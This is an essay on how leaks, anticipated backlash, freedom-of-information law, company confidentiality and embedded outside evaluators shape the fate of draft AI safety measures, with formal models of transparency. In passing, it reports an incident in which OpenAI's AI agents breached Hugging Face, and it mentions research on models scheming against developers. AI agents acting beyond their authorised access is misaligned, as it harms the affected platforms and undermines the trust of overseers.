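# Premature Disclosure and the Fate of Draft Safety Measures in AI Companies and Governments

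## What a draft safety measure is and how it can die before adoption

AI companies and governments make rules for building, testing and releasing AI systems, and those rules begin as drafts that few people see. A draft safety measure is a rule, policy, test or product change that a company or government has drafted to reduce harm from AI but has not yet adopted. It might be a company's plan to hold back a model until testing is finished, or a government order requiring such tests. A cautious proposal is a draft that would require more delay, restriction, testing or disclosure than current practice does. Cautious proposals usually require somebody to give up money, time or freedom of action, and many never take effect.

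The debate over whether confidentiality helps proposals of this kind is much older than AI, and most of the ideas for thinking about it come from the study of American government.

### One proposal and five ways it can end

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company thinks the company releases its models too soon after testing them. The researcher writes a two-page memo proposing a two-week wait between the end of safety testing and each release of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time), so that staff can look into odd results.

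The memo is invented, but companies do have procedures for considering proposals like it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document on how it manages catastrophic risks. Under the version issued in July 2026, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of what changed. A researcher's idea for changing the policy therefore has no formal standing until the chief executive and the officer take it up. The log covers only changes that passed, so outsiders can't learn from it what other changes people asked for.

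In the imagined company, the researcher's manager likes the memo and sends it to the lawyers. One of them worries that it reads as an admission that present testing is too short, which a plaintiff could quote. The commercial team has already promised a customer a date, and it points out that a rival could release a model during those two weeks. The leadership wonders how it would look to adopt the rule and then waive it. Any of these people may be a veto player, someone whose objection alone can stop a measure, and the researcher may never find out which of them was one.

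From here the proposal can end in five ways:

- Nobody ever writes it down. The researcher pictures the lawyer's reply and lets the idea go, or raises it over lunch and gets a shrug.
- A reviewer drops it. The memo exists, perhaps with comments in the margin, and the people who read it know why it failed.
- Reviewers weaken it. Two weeks becomes five days, then five days "where practicable", with an exemption if a competitor has announced a launch. The company adopts this and presents it as a new safeguard.
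- The leadership shelves it at the last moment, after everyone else has signed off, as the US government did in May 2026 with an order on testing frontier models.
- The company adopts it and never publishes it. Each model waits two weeks, but outsiders cannot hold the company to the rule, and a later chief executive can end it without explaining anything.

Any survival rate for draft safety measures depends on how one counts weakened and unpublished proposals, since both survive in some sense. Someone who has only the final text will count the five-day rule as a success.

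Repealing a rule already in force differs from dropping a draft because outsiders can compare the old text with the new one and complain. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped the pledge. Under a rule like the old pledge, anyone who writes in an internal draft that a model has reached the next level may be halting the company's work, which is a strong reason to leave that sentence out.

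It can be hard to tell which of the five ends a real proposal met. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside the two companies that November. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some questioned whether to train new models at all. Outsiders learned of the debates but cannot tell from this account whether anyone had put such a proposal in writing, let alone who had reviewed it.

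### How a draft gets out

Premature disclosure means that a draft or its contents reach outsiders before the people responsible have decided on it. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure by someone with access to the draft. A trial balloon is a disclosure that leaders arrange or tolerate to test the reaction. Selective disclosure means showing the draft to chosen outsiders, such as the firms it would affect, but not to the public. Somebody may also send the file to the wrong address. A court may order a draft's release, although US agencies can often resist such an order by invoking a legal privilege for drafts and advice written before a decision.

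Selective disclosure can be legitimate. Anthropic says it usually asks trusted outside experts to comment on drafts of its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models. Sharing a draft looks more suspect when the chosen outsider is a company that would have to pay for the measure.

Stephen Hess, a Brookings Institution scholar, sorted leaks by motive in a 1984 book, and many later writers have followed him. In a podcast, Hess (2017) ran through the list again:

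- the ego leak, which makes the leaker feel important
- the goodwill leak, which earns a future favour from a reporter
- the policy leak, a pitch for or against a proposal
- the animus leak, which settles a grudge
- the trial balloon
- the whistleblower leak

The policy leak matters most for draft safety measures, and it can come from a measure's supporters or its opponents. A researcher might leak the two-week memo to embarrass the leadership into adopting it, or a sales director might leak it so that customers complain.

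Hess was sceptical about trial balloons. In a passage that appears in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, he argued that people who favour a proposal usually have too much invested in it to expose it to the press. Those who leak one more likely want it defeated, and they will probably succeed, since it is "easier to generate opposition to almost anything" than to build support. If he is right, a "test of the reaction" is often a way of killing the proposal.

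The line between a leak and a trial balloon is blurry in practice. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the legal scholar Pozen (2013) used interviews and government records to study disclosures of classified information by the US executive branch. He separated leaks, which nobody authorised, from "plants", which the administration authorised to advance its own aims. He argued that much of what people call leaking falls between the two, in cases he called "pleaks", where an official talks to a reporter without clear permission or a clear prohibition. He also added types that Hess had left out: internecine leaks, in which one faction or agency tries to gain an advantage over another; counter-leaks, which dispute an earlier disclosure; and leaks that are merely careless.

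By most accounts, leaking is most common among senior people. Pozen cites a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s in which 42% of current and former senior officials said they had felt it appropriate to leak to the press at least once. Half of those approached replied, and the survey's designers thought the true figure was higher. Bulk releases of documents come from disaffected people. Senior people rarely need to hand over documents because reporters will take their word, so when one describes a draft to a journalist, the public may get a one-sided summary of a text it cannot check.

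Pozen argues that governments tolerate leaks because lax enforcement benefits leaders. It keeps the origin of any given story ambiguous, which leaves top officials free to plant their own, and it placates people who want more openness. The political scientist Sagar (2013) replied that legal, technological and political constraints have prevented the executive from stopping leaks, at least those that are truly unauthorised. On both accounts someone chooses which drafts the public sees, but Pozen's implies that these are partly the ones leaders were content to let out, while Sagar's gives less weight to leaders' wishes and more to the leaker's. Both were writing about state secrets, and it is unclear how far the argument applies to companies.

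Some apparent leaks come from public information. In 2017 Anthony Scaramucci, then joining the White House staff, suggested that the release of his financial disclosure form could be a felony, but the form had come out through a public records request, according to KSL's *All types of leaks*. Reporters can also piece together a story from public material so well that angry officials look for a leaker.

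### Anticipated backlash

A draft can be abandoned because people fear a leak, even if no leak happens. The lawyer in the imagined company, for example, might reject the memo because of how it would look in a newspaper. The lawyer would be responding to anticipated backlash, a hostile reaction that has not occurred but that people expect, and that changes what they propose.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich named the mechanism the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who remarked that public opinion had forced the Office to change its policy only once, over Venezuela. Crowe took this to mean that the public had little influence. Friedrich argued instead that officials seldom had to reverse themselves because they considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react. He concluded that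 one visible reversal is a sign of much more unseen influence.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates the rule with an American example. If a president sends Congress only bills that a majority will accept, Congress will pass all of them, and an observer who counts votes will wrongly conclude that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, an AI company whose leadership approves every safety proposal it receives may look committed to safety, but its staff may have learned not to send proposals that leadership would reject.

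The two authors had argued a year earlier, in "Two Faces of Power", that political scientists studied only the face of power that shows in open decisions and missed the other, which keeps issues from coming up for decision. They called this nondecision-making, and defined it as a situation in which prevailing values, accepted procedures and existing power relations prevent grievances "from developing into full-fledged issues". One of their examples came from a study of a small town where school administrators had serious complaints. The administrators knew that rural values dominated, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that most of its leaders were not professionals, so they kept quiet without anyone ever having ruled against them.

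Only the first of the five ends fits this definition well. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished nondecisions from decisions not to act, and a lawyer who rejects a memo has made a decision. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that even the narrower idea fails to separate covert control by particular people from a general bias that nobody in particular applies. This difference matters in practice because exposing an executive who quietly discourages safety memos might help, but there is no culprit to expose if the whole company takes speed for granted.

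People can also guess wrong about how others will react. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz proposed a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone gives way to an objection and later learns that the other person never held it, or would never have acted on it. The customer in the imagined company might not have minded waiting, but the commercial team can find out only by asking, which means showing someone the draft.

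After a leak leads to an embarrassing story, staff may write less frankly because they expect their own words to become public, which is known as a chilling effect. A leak can therefore harm unrelated proposals.

### Two rival claims

The first claim is that secrecy protects cautious drafts. An early draft is rough, and its drafters have not yet built a case for it. The measure would burden a few firms that can call a minister or a board member the same afternoon, while its benefits would be spread over people who have never heard of it. Early disclosure therefore helps whoever can organise faster. Hess's remark that opposition is easier to raise is consistent with this, but it is an experienced observer's judgement, and he offered no count to support it.

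The second claim is that secrecy lets opponents kill drafts unseen. The people who dislike the two-week delay most are in the commercial team and already have the memo, but those who might defend the delay, such as outside researchers or the company's own safety staff in other departments, haven't seen it. The leadership can reject the delay without explaining why, since nobody will ask. *Nondecision Making*, an encyclopedia entry, recommends bringing more people into the decision and making sure they know enough to take part. Officials who leak often seem to believe something similar. In the Harvard survey, one of the most common reasons they gave was to "gain attention for an issue or policy option", and another was to consolidate support outside government.

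These claims conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different opponents. Confidentiality gives a measure's supporters more time when the people inside favour it and the threat comes from outside, but it protects the opponent when that opponent is a colleague with a veto. The first claim is weakest when disclosure is selective, because once an affected firm has the text, keeping it from everyone else hides the draft from potential allies but not from its opponents.

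### Why the visible cases mislead

Studying only the drafts that leaked can give a misleading picture of how disclosure affects a draft's fate, because failed drafts that stayed secret are missing from the comparison. The numbers below are invented to show how large this error can be.

| | Drafts | Died | Survived | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed secret | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Leaked | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
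| All | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Counting only the visible cases can make leaks seem more harmful to drafts than they are. In an imaginary population of 100 draft safety measures, 80 stay secret and 60 of those die, while 20 leak and 10 of those die. The secret drafts die more often, but outsiders never see those 60 deaths. If the 20 secret survivors all become published policies, an observer who collects every visible case finds 20 drafts that never leaked, none of which died, and 20 that leaked, half of which died.

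Full records would remove that error, but the comparison would still be misleading because leakers choose what to leak. A death rate of 75% for unleaked drafts and 50% for leaked ones does not show that leaking saves drafts. The same figures could appear if leaking made drafts more likely to die. Ten of the 20 leaked drafts died. If opponents leaked only drafts that were close to adoption, and just 6 of the 20 would have died in secret, then leaking caused four more deaths. If desperate supporters leaked drafts that were already likely to die, and 18 of the 20 would have died in secret, then leaking prevented eight deaths.

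The table also omits proposals that nobody wrote down. If each of the 20 leaks led two researchers to keep an idea to themselves, 40 more proposals would be lost, with no document to count.

Even leaks are hard to count. Pozen cites a study that used a very strict definition and found that 2.3% of front-page national and foreign stories in two leading American newspapers between 1949 and 1969 relied mainly on leaks. A Senate committee, counting only classified information, found 147 disclosures in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. Reporters told Pozen that no objective test would reliably identify stories based on leaks. For AI drafts, the more useful evidence will come from settings where someone can also see the drafts that failed in secret, or where something other than a leaker's motives determined which deliberations became public.

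## The rules that keep drafts confidential

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 5 matters most for draft safety measures. It covers memos and letters within or between agencies that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. Courts read it as including the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold drafts and advice written before a decision. AI companies need no exemption, because the public has no general right to see their papers. The companies keep drafts confidential through contracts, limits on access and the threat of dismissal.

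### The American privilege

The usual statement of the privilege's purposes comes from a case about oil prices. After the 1973 embargo, federal auditors checked whether companies were obeying price controls, and when a regulation puzzled an auditor, one of the agency's regional lawyers would explain it in a memo. The Coastal States Gas Corporation argued that these memos, some 1,500 of them, amounted to unpublished law, and it sued to get them. Wald (1980), in *Coastal States Gas Corporation v. Department of Energy*, wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington and gave the privilege three purposes:

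- It lets subordinates give their superiors frank opinions without fear of public ridicule or criticism.
- It prevents premature disclosure of proposed policies, before the agency has settled on them.
- It avoids misleading the public with reasons that turn out not to be the agency's reasons for acting.

Only the first of these depends on candour. The aim of preventing premature disclosure would make sense even if no official feared speaking frankly, and it is close to the claim that secrecy protects cautious drafts. Wald offered no evidence that drafts fare better when outsiders cannot see them.

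To qualify for the privilege, a document must be "predecisional", meaning written before the agency adopted a policy, and "deliberative", meaning that it reflects the give-and-take of the agency's decision-making. Drafts, proposals and recommendations usually qualify, while purely factual material usually does not. A memo from a junior official to a senior one is more likely to qualify than one from a senior official to a junior one, which may only explain a decision already made. The agency must prove that the privilege applies and cannot simply assert it.

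The court ruled against the Department of Energy. Its lawyers' memos explained the rules to auditors and made no recommendations. Regional offices indexed the memos, trained new staff with them and relied on them as precedent, and the court would not let an agency build up "secret law" of this kind. The department had warned that its lawyers would be less candid if the memos were released, but Judge Wald found no candour in the fourteen samples in the record.

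Suppose an official at a federal agency had written the memo proposing a two-week wait before each model release. If a reviewer dropped, weakened or shelved the proposal, the agency could probably withhold the original memo. If the agency adopted the wait and applied it to companies without announcing it, the rule would be secret law and the agency would have to release it. Because the privilege protects proposals that fail but not rules the agency adopts, outsiders can't count the failures.

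Congress narrowed the privilege in 2016. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected general claims that disclosure would chill discussion and required agencies to explain the harm from releasing the particular records. The 2016 amendments also ended the privilege for records created at least 25 years before they are requested. A draft AI rule from 2026 would therefore lose this protection in 2051, too late to help anyone trying to revive the rule.

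The privilege also has gaps. It lets agencies withhold drafts but doesn't require them to, so an agency can publish one whenever it likes. Nor does it cover everything an agency shows to outsiders. In a 2001 case about water rights, *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users*, the Supreme Court held that papers exchanged between the department and a tribe with its own stake in the outcome were not internal to the agency, so Exemption 5 did not apply. An agency that emails a draft AI rule to the companies the rule would bind may therefore have to release the exchange, although a phone call would leave fewer records. The Act does not, however, apply to Congress or the president's immediate staff, so a requester may have no way to get a draft executive order that never left the White House.

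### The jeopardy finding that stayed secret

The Supreme Court's main recent ruling on the privilege concerned a cautious draft that its authors' superiors had not approved. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was writing a rule on cooling-water intakes, the structures that draw water into industrial plants to cool equipment. Aquatic animals get trapped in them and die. The Endangered Species Act required the EPA to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service about whether the rule would jeopardise protected species.

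The Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* reports that after the EPA revised its proposal in November 2013, the wildlife agencies prepared draft opinions concluding that the revised rule would cause jeopardy. Decision-makers at the two agencies did not approve the drafts or send them to the EPA because they thought that "more work needed to be done". Consultation continued, and the EPA changed its proposal again in 2014. The wildlife agencies then issued a joint final opinion finding no jeopardy, and the EPA adopted the 2014 version.

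The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the consultation records. The wildlife agencies released thousands of documents but withheld the jeopardy drafts. A federal appeals court ordered their release, reasoning that they were the agencies' final view of the 2013 proposal because no later opinion on that version existed. In March 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two.

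Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in her first majority opinion, wrote that a document is not final simply because nothing comes after it, since some proposals die "on the vine". The test was whether the agency treated the document as its final view. The label "draft" was relevant but not decisive. The consultation rules allowed changes even after a draft opinion had gone to the EPA, and the documents in this case had not yet been sent, so the majority called them drafts of draft opinions.

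The Sierra Club reasonably replied that the jeopardy drafts had in fact made the EPA change course. The majority answered that only legal consequences count. A document that leads another agency to rewrite its rule can still be predecisional if nobody has adopted it as a decision with legal effect.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. He accepted that an agency could normally withhold a draft of a draft, but thought that an ordinary draft opinion finding jeopardy should normally be public. He reasoned that once the wildlife agencies send the EPA such a draft, the EPA has only four ways to proceed, and a final opinion would leave it in nearly the same position. The dissenters doubted that the evidence showed whether the documents in this case were draft opinions or drafts of drafts, and would have sent the case back to find out.

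Breyer's approach better reflects how drafts influence decisions. A draft safety measure often works by frightening someone into a compromise, and under the majority's rule the public may never see the warning that led to the compromise. The majority's rule is easier to apply, however, because a court can more readily check whether someone with authority approved a text than trace the text's effects.

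The outcome for the fish is unclear. The staff's objections may have reached the EPA in conversation and led it to write a safer rule, in which case the finding had its intended effect without being published. The wildlife agencies may also have come under pressure to reach a more lenient conclusion. The published record is consistent with both explanations, and comparing the withheld drafts with the final opinion would help distinguish between them.

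Lawyers differ on how much the ruling changed. WilmerHale told clients in *U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) that the Court had strengthened agencies' ability to withhold drafts, while the Department of Justice, which advises agencies on the Act, said that the Court had introduced no new factors. SCOTUSblog's *Court Favors Deliberative Process Privilege Protections Over FOIA Transparency Goals* drew the broader lesson that candour in preliminary deliberations can outweigh transparency.

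The privilege belongs to the agency, not to the staff whose candour it is meant to protect. If a political appointee overrules a cautious draft, the staff who wrote it might welcome its publication, but the appointee's side decides whether to withhold it.

### Sections 35 and 36 in the UK

Two sections of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 can keep drafts confidential. Section 35 covers information that a government department holds about forming or developing government policy, along with communications between ministers. The section applies whether or not release would do harm. Section 36 covers information held by other public bodies, and departmental information outside section 35. It applies only if a "qualified person" (in a department, a minister) reasonably believes that disclosure would be likely to inhibit frank advice or discussion, or otherwise harm the conduct of public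 affairs.

Unlike Exemption 5, both sections require officials to weigh the public interest and release the information unless the case for secrecy is stronger. A British requester can therefore argue that a dropped AI safety proposal is important enough for people to see, whereas an American has to argue that release would do no foreseeable harm to the agency's deliberations. The argument that officials need a private space to think is strongest while a policy is still open and weakens once ministers have decided. After the decision, section 35 no longer protects the statistics behind it, and the whole section stops applying when a record is 20 years old.

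The candour argument has not always worked for British officials. In 2007 the Information Tribunal ordered the education department to release minutes of senior officials' meetings about school budgets. The tribunal said it expected civil servants to have the courage and independence to give frank advice anyway. UK researchers have asked officials directly whether they give such advice.

### Contracts, access and dismissal inside AI companies

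Company staff sign agreements not to reveal confidential information, which includes rejected safety memos. Some have also signed non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential.

OpenAI's exit agreements were the best-known example. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After press coverage, the company said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released most former staff from it. The duty of confidentiality remained. A former employee can now say in public that OpenAI releases models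 too quickly, but may still breach that duty by quoting a memo that proposed a delay.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Among other things, they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, which would cover some leaks of abandoned proposals.

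Companies also restrict which of their own staff can see a draft. They have security and competitive reasons to do so, and *Coastal States* points to a legal one. The Department of Energy had also claimed attorney-client privilege, which companies can use too. Wald rejected the claim partly because the department had let the memos circulate freely. To keep the privilege, an organisation must limit such advice to the people authorised to speak or act for it on the subject. A company that wants to keep its lawyer's comments on a safety proposal out of a later lawsuit therefore has a reason to show them to few people, even among its safety staff.

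Staff who break the rules on information can lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over what it called a leak. A larger dispute followed in the autumn of 2026, when the company fired two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a safety programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

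OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reasons for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited a pattern of misconduct in handling information and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public post included in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. Korbak said the company told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was fired over her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. All three denied leaking concerns to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra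 model.

In a joint letter they wrote that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the letter doesn't measure how many colleagues have stopped speaking openly. Still, the firings can discourage openness whether or not they were justified. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so an employee deciding whether to send METR an awkward document has to guess whether doing so could get them fired, and it is safer not to send it.

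### Who may report a dropped proposal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that train frontier models if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law's transparency rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

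The law allows the report to go to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list journalists as recipients.

A researcher who gives a newspaper the memo on the two-week wait therefore gets no protection from SB 53. Sending it to the attorney general probably wouldn't be enough either, since a company breaks no law by rejecting a good idea, and a missing two-week wait is not in itself a specific and substantial danger. The law would protect a report to the attorney general if the memo contained evidence of such a danger, such as test results showing that a model about to go on sale could help someone build a biological weapon. It would also protect the report if the company had promised the wait in the safety framework that SB 53 makes large developers publish,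 and then skipped it. In both cases the protection is for reporting the danger or the broken promise, and the abandoned proposal is just supporting evidence. If the company rejected the safeguard before it got into the published framework, there is no broken promise to report.

Federal law has not filled the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if that failure broke no other law. Proposals were still before Congress in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged legislators to widen them. The next month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards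 had stalled.

Even under a broad statute, retaliation would be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell which account is true, and a court might struggle to as well.

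### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outside evaluators work inside the companies and publish some of what they find. This is also selective disclosure, but these evaluators have no stake in defeating a safety measure.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the main terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's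 own risk assessors use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

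A rejected safety proposal does not clearly fit any of those example categories. If METR came across one, it could perhaps report it. But a lawyer's comments in the margin would be privileged, and they might be the only record of why the proposal was rejected.

OpenAI sets tighter terms for the four assessors named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which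 covers nearly every internal draft. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

These rights come with some safeguards against abuse. Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Showing the committee what the public can't see is a reasonable compromise if the committee is willing to act on what it learns.

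Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, also secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six spending four months on the alignment of models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo used that right within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) cited outside researchers who thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

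NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, as having promised "employee level" access, but Transluce said its access was not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had feared in October that OpenAI would use their firings to end METR's work or to give outside auditors much less access. METR kept a place, but the narrow scope is consistent with their fear of reduced access. This doesn't show that the firings contributed to the narrow scope.

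Controlling what an evaluator sees may matter more than controlling what it publishes, because it cannot publish what it never saw. Redaction, however, can make an evaluator's findings hard to check. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the company could not share the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

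The same episode showed what a reader with inside access can catch. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of that report expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate of just under two and stating that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned about the difference between the two versions without a leak of either.

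### What the rules assume about candour

Judges have mostly treated the link between secrecy and candour as common sense. Wald took it from the Supreme Court's 1974 decision ordering President Nixon to hand over his tapes. That decision cited "human experience" as evidence that people who expect publicity will "temper candor with a concern for appearances". This is plausible, but the British tribunal assumed that good officials would speak frankly regardless, with no more data than the Americans had. Section 36 requires only a minister's reasonable opinion. The American requirement to show foreseeable harm comes closer to demanding evidence, though agencies usually supply an official's prediction about how colleagues will behave.

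The *Sierra Club* drafts are also weak evidence that confidentiality encourages candor. Agency staff could expect some confidentiality when they recorded an unwelcome finding, but nobody knows whether they would have recorded it in a document meant for publication. The wildlife agencies publish their final opinions, including ones that find jeopardy, so publicity does not always prevent frank conclusions. It may do more to discourage staff from writing down tentative doubts earlier in the process.

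AI companies rarely use the candour argument when they explain these arrangements to outsiders. Anthropic cited misuse and competition as reasons for keeping information private, but not the need for frank internal advice. Its agreement with METR depends on staff talking openly to people who may publish what they learn. If the American courts are right that people are less candid when they expect disclosure, those staff should become more guarded in what they write down. Comparing internal safety memos from before and after October 2026 would be one way to test this.

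## Formal models of secret and open deliberation, and laboratory tests of them

The judges who linked secrecy to candour were making a claim about incentives, and economists and political scientists have built formal models to work out when it holds. They specify who is involved, what each person wants and what outsiders can see, then derive how people would behave if each pursued those aims shrewdly. Researchers can use these models to identify the conditions under which secrecy helps, but not to measure how many officials hold back in real life.

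The usual starting point is a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that an employer worried about a worker slacking never loses by knowing more about the worker. This counts against secrecy, so a case for secrecy has to rest on some other problem. Most of the models below use career concerns, meaning that experts want others to think they are able and will distort their advice to seem so.

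### Seeing the advice or seeing how it turned out

AI companies usually justify secrecy by citing misuse and rivals. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, set aside such third-party reasons and asked whether an employer could gain from secrecy purely through its effect on an adviser. In his model, the adviser chooses between two actions after receiving a private hint about which is right, and more capable advisers get better hints. The adviser doesn't know their own ability and wants only to seem capable. The employer wants the right action and wants to learn whether the adviser is worth keeping.

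Prat compared an employer who sees only whether the action turned out to be right with one who also sees which action the adviser chose. His numerical example is abstract, but it translates easily. Suppose a safety adviser must recommend either delaying or releasing a new model, which is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess when the model is safe, while a bad adviser guesses every time. If advisers follow their hints and the employer sees the advice, the employer will assign these probabilities to the adviser being good:

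| | Model was dangerous | Model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommended delay | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Adviser recommended release | 0 | 1/2 |

Recommending delay never makes an adviser look worse than recommending release would, and it sometimes makes the adviser look much better. An adviser whose hint points to release will therefore recommend delay anyway, so the employer can no longer assume that advice follows the evidence. In the simplest remaining outcomes, the adviser gives the same answer whatever the hint, so the advice is right half the time and the employer learns nothing about the adviser's ability.

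An employer who sees only results puts the chance that the adviser is good at 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. The adviser can then look good only by being right, so they follow the hint and are right 5/8 of the time.

Prat's model has no status quo, since neither action wins by default, and it doesn't predict that visible advice will be less cautious. Once advisers stop using their hints, they may always recommend delay or never recommend it, depending on what the employer would think of someone who broke the pattern. So a cautious proposal could do very well in public for reasons unrelated to its merits.

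The damage also depends on ability mattering more for recognising one kind of model than the other. If dangerous and safe models were equally common, and good advisers were better than bad ones by the same margin at recognising each, Prat's condition for honest advice would hold even with the employer watching.

The argument for hiding advice is harder to apply when nobody sees the results. If a company holds a model back, people may never learn what it would have done. If the advice is hidden too, nobody can judge the adviser, who then has no career reason to follow the evidence. However, *Costly transparency* (2012) found that, for some prior beliefs about which action is right, the employer should see either the expert's action or its consequences, but not both.

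### Bargaining in front of an audience

Safety measures often come out of negotiations between people who answer to different groups. The political scientist David Stasavage modelled such negotiations in "Open-Door or Closed-Door?" (2004). In his model, representatives want a good agreement but also want their constituents to trust them, and constituents can't be sure whose side a representative is on. When constituents can watch, refusing to compromise is a way to show loyalty. Representatives therefore take harder positions than they would in private, and talks are more likely to fail.

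Stasavage built on an economic model, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, in which negotiators differ in how well they can read the other side's preferences, and their constituents don't know how skilled they are. Constituents see only the final outcome of closed talks but every move in open ones, so less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in open talks to pass as skilled.

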